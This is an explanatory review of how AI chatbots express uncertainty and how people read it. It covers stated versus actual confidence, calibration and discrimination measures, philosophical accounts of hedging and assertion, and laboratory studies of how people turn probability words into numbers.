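# How AI Systems Express Uncertainty and How People Read Their Confidence

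## Stated, actual and perceived confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose, and their wrong answers often read much like their right ones. Readers have to judge how far to trust an answer, often with only its wording to go on. Researchers in computer science, linguistics and psychology study how that wording conveys certainty or doubt, whether it matches anything inside the model, and what people do after reading it.

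Suppose someone asks a chatbot in what year the Suez Canal opened. The reply could take at least four forms:

- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. I am 85% confident."
- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. AI can make mistakes, so check important information."

All four give the same (correct) year. The version with nothing added is a plain statement, which most readers would probably take as settled. "I think" is a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim, so readers can infer from it that there is some doubt but not how much. A strengthener, such as "I am sure", makes a claim stronger. Linguists class both as epistemic markers, words or phrases that show how committed a speaker is to a claim.

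A confidence percentage looks exact, but people disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users and showed them designs with confidence figures such as 85%. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between these interpretations during a single interview.

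The last version carries a routine disclaimer that appears whether or not the answer is doubtful, so it does not help readers judge the claim about the Suez Canal. They may not learn much about chatbots from it either. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans and found that 70% already thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. In an exploratory study of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some took such a warning as a sign of honesty.

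### Three kinds of confidence

**Stated confidence** is how much certainty an answer expresses, in words or as a number. A common way to compare words with numbers is to score their decisiveness, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give a claim based on its wording alone. A plain statement scores close to 1, and "I have no idea, but maybe 1869" scores close to 0.

**Actual confidence** is how strongly the model's computations favour one answer over the alternatives. The term does not imply that the model feels certain. If a model would answer 1869 every time it was asked a question, its actual confidence is high. If it would answer 1869 six times in ten and 1859 the other four, its actual confidence is much lower, even though the one answer a user sees may look the same.

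**Perceived confidence** is the probability a reader assigns to an answer being right after reading it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this "human confidence" in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. It can depend on many things besides epistemic markers, including the topic, the length of the answer and what the reader already knew. Hedging can also reduce how sure an answer sounds more than it reduces how likely the answer seems to be right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges on an AI partner's incorrect turns cut its apparent confidence from about 86 to 36 points, but lowered estimates of its correctness by only 17.

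Stated, actual and perceived confidence can differ in three ways. The *faithfulness gap* is the difference between stated and actual confidence, as when a model states an answer plainly but would often answer differently on a second try. The *interpretation gap* is the difference between stated and perceived confidence, as when a reader takes "85%" to mean "already verified". The *perception gap* is the difference between actual and perceived confidence, and is the net result of the other two. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate it with a multiple-choice question that the model answered incorrectly. The model's confidence in its answer was 0.46, while the reader's was 0.95. In their experiments, readers of ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

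The perception gap can be zero even when the other two gaps are not. Suppose a model is 60% sure but writes "I am 85% sure", and a sceptical reader marks that down to 60%. The model's overstatement and the reader's discount cancel out. A reader who took the sentence at face value would end up 25 points too high.

### Estimating actual confidence

Nobody can look up a model's actual confidence directly. Researchers estimate it, mostly in one of two ways.

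One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use token probabilities. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. Open questions are harder because the same fact can be worded in many ways. For these, they used a method called P(True), in which they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

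The other way to measure actual confidence is repeated sampling. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) drew 20 further answers to each question, had another model judge which of them contradicted the original, and used the share that did not as the measure of confidence. If five of the 20 new answers give a different year for the canal's opening, actual confidence in 1869 is measured as 0.75. An answer of "November 1869" counts as agreement because it doesn't contradict the original.

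Each method gives only a proxy for a model's actual confidence, and sometimes a clearly bad one. When exactly one of four options is correct, a model's confidence in them should total 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average total exceeded 100% under every estimation method, including P(True), and ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat token probabilities as a signal that researchers can access in open models, not as the truth about a model's uncertainty.

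A model's stated confidence can conflict with how it acts. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small models from the Qwen family. When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The same models could also choose to answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where their stated confidence was 90 or more. Larger models may be more consistent, but the result is a reason not to treat any single measure as the model's belief. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated numbers or token probabilities do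 better can also change with how researchers set up the comparison.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When it is perfect, claims held with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Stated, actual and perceived confidence can each be measured against accuracy, and one may be better calibrated than another.

The usual score is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, weighting each group by its size:

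$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |

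The 60% group is perfectly calibrated. The 90% group is 15 points too confident and contains 0.6 of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, short for area under the curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which makes 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 of them. The two tie in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. So the AUC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, which is not much better than a coin flip. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts only outright wins. That makes no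 difference when ties are rare, but here it would give 0.34.)

The two measures can disagree because calibration error measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, while AUC measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. If every "90%" in the table were changed to "75%", the calibration error would drop to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.58 because the order of the answers would be the same. A model that stated 69% for every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, because 69 of the 100 answers are right, but its AUC would be 0.5 and its stated confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Conversely, a model that stated 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one would have a calibration error of 0.43 but an AUC of 1, because its stated confidence would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

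Ghosh and colleagues tested real models on 842 questions and found a lower calibration error for stated confidence (0.037) than for agreement among sampled answers (0.070). Stated confidence had the lower error because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, but it scored only half as high as agreement did on a measure of how well each separated right answers from wrong ones.

Readers who want to know which answers to check need discrimination, which is harder to achieve than calibration. A developer can often repair calibration by relabelling, as above, but relabelling two groups cannot identify which of the 60 confident answers are the 15 wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put typical AUCs for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, using the best signals that researchers can extract from models. They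 then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Hedges that models offer without being asked may discriminate even less well, with an AUC of 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026).

### Calibration is not faithfulness

Faithfulness is the match between stated and actual confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers usually score it as one minus the average gap between an answer's decisiveness and the model's actual confidence.

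In the earlier example, 75% of the 60 answers stated at 90% were right. If repeated sampling shows that the model's actual confidence in them was also 90%, the wording was faithful and the actual confidence was too high. If sampling instead gives 75%, the actual confidence matched the accuracy and the wording inflated it. The calibration error is 0.09 in both cases, but better wording would fix only the second.

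The two ideals can conflict on a single claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that learned from conspiracy channels and is highly confident in a false claim. To be calibrated, the model should hedge the claim heavily, because claims of that sort are usually false, but to be faithful it should state the claim firmly, because it is confident. They prefer faithfulness, partly because it is more feasible. A model's own confidence is in principle available to it, while calibration on individual answers requires it to tell its true claims from its false ones, which it does badly. If it can't tell them apart, they argue, calibration will push it to hedge everything equally. The remaining errors, confident and faithfully expressed, are "honest mistakes" in the words of the 2026 paper, and only more knowledge will remove them.

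A person who asks about the Suez Canal wants to know about the canal, so a badly informed model will mislead them even if it reports its certainty faithfully. Under the 2026 proposal, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, but Warren and colleagues do not report that reading from their interviews. Faithfulness therefore helps readers only as far as the model's actual confidence tracks its accuracy, and only if they know what the words mean. It does have one practical advantage, which is that researchers can score it for a single answer, whereas calibration is defined only over a group of answers.

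### Reliance

Perceived confidence is a belief, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI answer without checking it. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong answer without checking it, and under-reliance is refusing a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because time pressure or workload can lead people to use a system whatever they think of it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments.

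Definitions of over-reliance vary, which affects how many cases are counted. The simple definition counts any acceptance of wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter one, in which the user decides alone before seeing the AI's advice and over-relies only by switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Someone who switches from one wrong answer to another would count as over-relying under the simple definition but not the stricter one. Both definitions judge by outcome, so a person who sensibly accepts answers with a 95% chance of being right would be counted as over-relying one time in twenty.

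The 100 answers above show how this connects to discrimination. A user who accepts all of them over-relies 31 times. A user who accepts only the answers stated at 90% over-relies 15 times and under-relies 24 times. That is 39 mistakes instead of 31, so the second policy is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than one and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. The user could avoid this trade-off by checking the 40 answers stated at 60%.

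### Kinds of evidence

Several fields have studied the gaps between stated, actual and perceived confidence. Philosophers and linguists reason about what a hedge or a plain statement should tell a listener, which gives grounds for expecting a gap but not for estimating its size. Psychologists have long asked people to turn words such as "unlikely" into numbers, and intelligence agencies, climate scientists and medical bodies have tried to fix those numbers in official lists. Computer scientists give language models similar word tests, compare stated with actual confidence on sets of questions, count how often assistants hedge unasked, and look in training data for the reasons. These tests can be large and exact, but they don't measure how readers respond. Experiments with users do, and some record decisions as well as impressions, though often on short tasks with invented stakes. Trials of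 remedies use both kinds of test, since a change in wording can bring a model's answers closer to its actual confidence without changing people's decisions.

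## Theory: what hedges and plain statements tell a listener

Most people who heard a friend say "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" would assume that she knew the date, even though she didn't say how sure she was or where she got it. Philosophers have explained this in two ways, one based on how people cooperate in conversation and the other on what a person does by asserting something.

### Why silence sounds certain

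People in a conversation normally expect each other to be helpful. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) broke that expectation down into maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. Under the maxim of quality, they should try to say what is true and avoid saying things for which they "lack adequate evidence".

The two maxims can clash. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France and one wants to visit a friend. She asks where the friend lives, and her companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." He knows this is too vague to be useful. She has no reason to think he is refusing to help, so she concludes that he doesn't know the town and couldn't be more precise without going beyond his evidence. Grice calls this a conversational implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it.

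The same reasoning applies to a precise answer. If the friend who gave the date of the canal had only been guessing, she could easily have added "I think", and she knew that her doubt would matter to the person asking. She didn't add it, so she presumably had good evidence. This inference depends on her hedging when she has doubts. If she never hedged, the listener could learn nothing from the missing "I think".

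A speaker can cancel an implicature, for instance by adding "but I'm only guessing". Words that stress certainty have less predictable effects. Grice describes someone who is asked whether something is true, says yes, then volunteers that it is certain and lists the evidence. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is that sure, or may gather that the matter is controversial. So "I am certain that the Suez Canal opened in 1869" could sound less settled than the plain statement.

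*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies the two maxims to language models, covering style as well as epistemic markers. It contrasts a cautious sentence, that some studies suggest sleep loss may impair one kind of memory, with one claiming that sleep loss "without question" destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. No single body of evidence could support the second sentence. Part of its force comes from dramatic phrasing, which a count of hedges and strengtheners would miss.

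### Does asserting mean claiming to know?

Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, defends a more direct explanation. He argues that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it because a rule of assertion requires them to assert only what they know.

Much of Benton's evidence comes from sentences that sound odd. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" could well be true, yet nobody can sensibly say it. Benton argues that the first half presents the speaker as knowing that it is raining, and the second half denies this. Such sentences are called Moorean, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "How do you know?" is also a natural reply to a plain statement, even though the speaker never mentioned knowledge. With a hedge, "Perhaps Amia went home early, but I don't know" sounds fine, while "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" sounds strange. People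 seem to use hedges to show that they don't know.

Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, distinguishes Benton's claim that a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing from the further claim that a speaker who doesn't know has broken a rule. Graham is willing to grant the first but rejects the second, partly because of experiments about a watch collector called Maria. Maria checks her careful inventory, tells a guest that she owns a certain Rolex, and turns out to be wrong. When the philosopher John Turri asked people whether Maria *should* tell the guest this, over 80% said no. But "should" can be about reaching a goal as well as following a rule, and Maria's goal was to tell the truth. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann asked instead whether she should have said it, after the fact, and 155 of 200 participants accepted her false statement. Other researchers asked whether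 she was *permitted* to say it, and nearly 77% said yes.

So people seem to tolerate honest mistakes, but Maria had checked an inventory. The experiments give no reason to think people would be as tolerant of a speaker who sounded just as sure without checking anything.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, make the more basic objection that people routinely assert things they don't know and listeners don't mind. In their example, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food to dinner, with the rest split among three other cuisines. Asked what John will bring, he says, "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all." This seems ordinary. Someone who overheard it could report that Liam *thinks* John will bring Indian, but it would be odd to report that Liam is certain of it.

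Mandelkern and Dorst propose that, instead of following the knowledge rule, speakers should say the strongest thing they believe about the question. "John will bring something" is more likely to be true than "John will bring Indian" but much less useful, so speakers trade accuracy against informativeness, and the right balance depends on the context. A shopper who asks a grocery clerk where the butternut squash is just wants a helpful pointer. Someone who urgently needs to deposit a check and asks whether the bank is open needs a more reliable answer, so a speaker who isn't sure should say "I think it's open".

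They still have to explain why Moorean sentences sound so bad. Their tentative answer is that speakers must act as if they were absolutely certain while making an assertion, even when everyone knows they aren't. For example, a game-show contestant can admit to having no idea when a war started and then, when the host insists on an answer, say "The war started in 1760." So even on this view a plain statement sounds certain, but listeners shouldn't take that apparent certainty as a report of how sure the speaker is.

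### A speaker with one tone

The weak standard works between people because the listener can usually tell which standard the speaker is using. That is harder with a chatbot that states everything plainly. It gives directions to the squash and the maximum safe dose of a painkiller in the same tone, so the reader has to guess how much evidence supports each.

Suppose half of such a chatbot's answers are 95% likely to be right and the other half 60%. If Benton is right, the chatbot presents every answer as knowledge, and a reader who accepts that will be too confident about all of them, especially the weaker half. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, an experienced reader will treat the answers as best guesses and give each one the average chance of being right, 77.5%. She isn't overconfident overall, but she trusts the good answers 17.5 points too little and the weak ones 17.5 points too much.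 So if the objection holds, plain statements need not mislead readers about a chatbot's overall accuracy, but readers still can't tell from the wording which answers to check.

Some philosophers doubt that chatbots assert anything, because they think assertion requires intentions, which models may lack. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar does make an assertion, and so claims knowledge it has no basis for. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position and call chatbots "proto-assertors". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that people may be able to gain knowledge from a message as long as some underlying information reliably causes it, whether or not the message counts as an assertion. The same test seems right for hedges. A model's "I think" can be useful even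 if the model has no intentions, as long as the model uses it when its actual confidence is low and not when it is high.

A model could know the conventions without following them. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether it made sense for a speaker named Robin to say them. Like people, the models generally found these sentences worse than coherent ones but better than outright contradictions. The models were also much more accepting when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, by 53 points on average for those that reasoned before answering.

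The researchers then asked the models what Robin could say in various states of mind, and separately what state of mind she could be in given what she had said. The two sets of answers were inconsistent with each other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The experiments used a fictional speaker, so they don't show how models handle their own uncertainty when answering users, but they do suggest that a model's ability to explain the rules of assertion is weak evidence that it follows them.

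### Learning from confident mistakes

The confidence heuristic is psychologists' term for the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of competence. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme estimates. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

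Trusting confident speakers is a sensible shortcut if confident people are usually right, and listeners can drop it when they learn otherwise. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error does more damage to a witness who was confident about it than to one who wasn't. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people at first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the less confident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know*, concluded from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration,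 and then go by that evidence.

Some listeners discount high confidence even before they see an error. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain, so hedging on a question with an obvious answer probably doesn't make an adviser seem more expert.

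Chatbot users can sometimes make the same correction as the mock jurors. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within seconds whether it works, but someone who asks for a historical date and repeats it at dinner may never learn that it was wrong. People probably also check the answers that look odd, so they catch implausible errors and miss plausible ones.

Even a user who catches a chatbot's errors needs its confidence to vary. The mock jurors could shift their trust from the confident witness to the hesitant one. But if a chatbot states everything plainly, its user can respond to errors only by trusting all its answers less. If it hedges some answers, she can keep track of whether those turn out wrong more often.

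A listener needs a lot of feedback to learn precisely how far to trust a speaker's stated confidence. Suppose a chatbot labels answers "95% confident" when they are right 85% of the time, and a user checks 20 of them. On average she will find three errors, while the label implies one. But about 18% of the time she will find one error or none, and the label will seem accurate. What she learns about one topic also may not apply to another, since a model that is bad at restaurant opening hours may be good at nineteenth-century history.

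### When a hedge is worth saying

A hedge is useful if it leads someone to make a better decision. The simplest decision is whether to check an answer before acting on it. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that always catches an error and supplies the right answer. Acting without checking has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the reader should check when

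$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With L = 100 and c = 20, the threshold is p = 0.8.

Half of the earlier chatbot's answers are 95% reliable and half are 60% reliable. If it hedges none of them, a reader who knows this mix can only treat each one as 77.5% reliable. Accepting an answer unchecked then carries an expected loss of 22.5, compared with a loss of 20 for checking it, so she checks them all. If the chatbot hedges the less reliable half, she can accept the plain answers, at an expected loss of 5, and check the hedged ones, at a loss of 20. Her average loss per answer falls to 12.5.

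| What the chatbot does | What the reader does | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges nothing; reader believes everything | Accepts all | 22.5 |
| Hedges nothing; reader knows the mix | Checks all | 20 |
| Hedges every answer | Checks all | 20 |
| Hedges only the 60% answers | Checks the hedged half | 12.5 |

Hedging every answer is no better than hedging none for a reader who already knows the mix, and the same is true of a routine disclaimer. A disclaimer could reduce the loss by 2.5 per answer for a reader who had believed everything, if it led her to start checking, but it can't bring her loss down to 12.5.

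Hedging also depends heavily on discrimination, because hedges help less when some good answers get them and some weak ones don't. Suppose the chatbot mislabels a fifth of each group. The plain answers are now right 88% of the time and the hedged ones 67%. The reader should still accept the plain answers and check the hedged ones, but her average cost rises to 16, and she loses nearly half of the original saving of 7.5.

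Whether a hedge helps also depends on the reader's loss from a wrong answer and the cost of checking. With L still at 100, hedging the weaker half helps only if a check costs between 5 and 40. Below 5, she should check even the 95% answers, and above 40, she should accept even the 60% ones, so the hedge doesn't change what she does. If her loss is 1,000 and a check costs 20, she should check any answer that is less than 98% likely to be right, including the 95% ones. The chatbot usually doesn't know which reader it is talking to, so no single rule about when to hedge will suit them all.

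Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only half of them, it prevents only half the expected loss, and with the original costs the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A hedge is of little use to people who have no good way to check the claim.

So far the reader has understood every hedge correctly, but she could misread one. Suppose the model is 75% likely to be right and writes "probably", which she takes to mean 90%. She skips the check because she expects an unchecked answer to cost her 10. The true expected cost is 25, which is 5 more than the 20 a check costs. If the answer is instead 90% likely to be right and she reads "probably" as 75%, she spends 20 on a check when accepting the answer would have had an expected cost of 10. Reading 60% as 75% makes no difference, because both are below her threshold and she checks either way. Laboratory studies have measured how much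 people differ in their readings of such words.

### Words or numbers

The obvious way to prevent misreadings is to give a number, since "75%" leaves less room for interpretation than "probably". A number also helps when the speaker doesn't know the stakes, because each reader can compare it with her own threshold for acting. Someone checking a painkiller dose and someone settling a bet can rightly act differently on the same figure.

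In *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities*, Ido Erev and Brent Cohen (1990) found that speakers preferred to express uncertainty in words, while listeners preferred to receive it as numbers. They called this the preference paradox. One possible reason is that words are easier to produce and harder to prove wrong, and a speaker with only a rough feeling may think a number would be dishonest. Listeners may prefer numbers because they have to make decisions based on what they hear.

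Estimates of a model's actual confidence are also rough, so "83%" may suggest false precision. People don't always understand numbers as intended, either. The chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what "85%" was a percentage of. Words can also give reasons for doubt. "I may be mixing this up with the Panama Canal" gives no probability, but it is more useful than "75%" to someone deciding what to look up.

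Words can convey as much about accuracy as numbers. In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, 634 participants each tried to pick faces they had seen out of 16 lineups, then gave their confidence on a numerical scale, on a verbal scale or in their own words. Confidence predicted accuracy even when people used their own words, consistent with earlier studies in which verbal reports predicted accuracy as well as numbers did. However, a researcher with hundreds of witnesses can work out how often each phrase goes with a correct choice, while someone reading a single "probably" from a chatbot has to guess how likely the answer is to be correct.

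A model could give both a number and words, as in "probably, about 75%". The number would reduce misreading, and the words around it could explain the doubt. This wouldn't help if the number itself were wrong, though. If a model writes "90%" on answers that are right 75% of the time, a reader who understands the number will skip the same check and lose the same 5.

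## Laboratory studies: how people turn probability words into numbers

A reader who takes "probably" to mean 90% when the answer has a 75% chance of being right may skip a check she should have made. Psychologists have studied such misreadings since the 1960s, mostly by asking people what probability a word means to them.

### Averages

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to assign numbers to 41 words and phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but the numbers for phrases that look like opposites did not add up to 1. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, where an exact opposite would have been 0.21.

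Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled the averages from 20 studies of the numbers people assign to probability words, covering 52 expressions and groups that included students, physicians and science writers. For most expressions the averages differed only modestly, even though the studies used different questions and settings. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves an expression's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and that negating the expression puts it about that same halved distance from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean 85% and "unlikely" should mean 15%.

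Under this rule, the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, not 100. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found a similar gap in the real averages. They calculated from Mosteller and Youtz's figures that the two words fall 15 points short of 100, and that "very likely" and "very unlikely" fall 7 points short. So people place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely". If a chatbot gave a claim a 30% chance and called it "unlikely", many readers would think of a number closer to 15%.

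*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), the largest recent synthesis, combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and averaged the numbers people assigned to 35 phrases. The averages ranged from 7% for "impossible", which Mosteller and Youtz had put at 1%, to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. About half the studies used students and only one used patients, so the averages may not describe the public very well.

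People agree more about the order of probability words than about the numbers they stand for. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different values. If readers agree that "very likely" expresses more confidence than "likely", a chatbot can use the two phrases to show which of its answers deserve more trust, even when readers disagree about the percentages. In the terms used earlier, the chatbot can convey discrimination if readers agree on the order, but it can convey calibration only if they also agree on the numbers.

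### How far individuals differ

The table below gives typical readings for eight phrases. Six come from *Perception of Probability Words*, a University of Illinois survey of 123 people, and each is the midpoint of the range that holds the middle half of the answers. For "highly likely", the table uses the median from the same survey, which *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) reports. For "possible", the average is from Mosteller and Youtz, as cited by Petridis and colleagues, and the spread is from *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995).

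| Phrase | Typical reading | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94% | Middle half of readers: 90–98% |
| Highly likely | 90% | Give or take 8 points |
| Likely | 70% | Middle half of readers: 65–75% |
| Better than even | 57.5% | Middle half of readers: 55–60% |
| About even | 50% | Middle half of readers: all at 50% |
| Possible | 37% | Range that a typical reader accepts: over 50 points wide |
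| Highly unlikely | 7.5% | Middle half of readers: 5–10% |
| Almost no chance | 3% | Middle half of readers: 1–5% |

Some of these ranges look narrow partly because people tend to choose round numbers. In the Illinois survey, 86% of answers ended in 0 or 5, so the answers in a range of 65–75% are mostly 65, 70 or 75. The ranges also leave out half the readers. Vogel and colleagues report that participants in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) placed "likely" anywhere from 50% to 95%. With the 80% threshold from the earlier example, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 50% would check the answer, and one who takes it to mean 95% wouldn't.

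People also differ in the words they choose. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which 20 people put 11 probabilities into their own words and came up with 111 distinct phrases.

### Membership functions

A survey that asks for one number also misses the range of probabilities for which a person would use a word. Someone who answers 70% for "likely" might be just as happy to use the word for 65%, and a little less happy to use it for 85%. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) represented this range with a membership function, a curve that scores how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

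In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) compared two ways of measuring these curves with 20 graduate students. In the simpler one, a student saw a word such as "likely" on a screen above a circle divided into a red and a yellow part. The student imagined spinning a pointer over the circle, and the size of the yellow part showed the chance of landing on yellow without numbers. The student then moved an arrow along a line, far to the right if "likely" described that chance very well and far to the left if it didn't describe it at all.

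For "likely", the yellow part covered 50%, 59%, 68%, 77%, 86% or 95% of the circle. Each student judged each size twice, and the researchers averaged the two judgements and rescaled the results so that the highest was 1. An invented student might end up with these scores:

| Chance of yellow | 50% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "likely" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

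For this student, the best example of something "likely" is a 77% chance. If she uses the word wherever it fits at least half as well as in the best case, she uses it from 59% to 86%. To sum up her curve as one number, researchers can average the probabilities, giving more weight to those that fit better. With $\mu(p)$ as the fit at probability $p$:

$$W = \frac{\sum p\,\mu(p)}{\sum \mu(p)} = \frac{2.773}{3.8} \approx 0.73$$

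The other method showed two circles at once and asked which one the word described better, and by how much. The students' curves had much the same shapes under both methods, but the direct ratings tended to be higher, which widened the curves and made the words look vaguer. The paired comparisons agreed slightly better with a separate task in which students ranked the circles.

Individual students were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.86 between their scores from two sessions, usually a day or two apart. But they differed substantially from one another, and Rapoport and colleagues argued that averaging curves across people is meaningless. Their argument conflicts with the studies that average ratings. Mosteller and Youtz saw stable averages as a reason to think that people could agree on fixed meanings, but an average can be stable even when each person means something different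 by the same word.

The shape of the curve also varies from person to person. Wallsten and Budescu report that 67% of the curves for "unlikely" rose to a peak and fell again, while 25% kept rising as the probability approached zero. Someone with a peaked curve may consider a 1% chance too small to call merely "unlikely", though the word fits it very well for someone whose curve keeps rising. The curves seem to reflect how a person uses these words, since Wallsten and colleagues could use them to predict which of two words that person would choose for a given probability.

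### The trouble with "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz found modest variation, except for "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. Petridis and colleagues describe the answers as splitting into two groups, one near 0% and one near 50%, so an average of 37% may describe almost nobody's answer. For example, if a quarter of readers answered 2% and the rest answered 50%, the average would be 38%.

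"It is possible that the canal opened in 1859" can reasonably mean that the speaker can't quite rule it out, or that it has a fair chance of being true. In the experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, 20 of the 200 curves had no sensible shape, and 9 of those 20 were for "possible". The students couldn't have clearly shown the first reading, a probability near zero, because the experiment offered only probabilities from 32% to 77% for "possible".

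"Possible" is therefore a poor hedge for a chatbot, because it can reassure one user and alarm another, and neither has any reason to suspect that others read the word differently.

### What moves the reading

The same person will also read the same word differently depending on what it describes.

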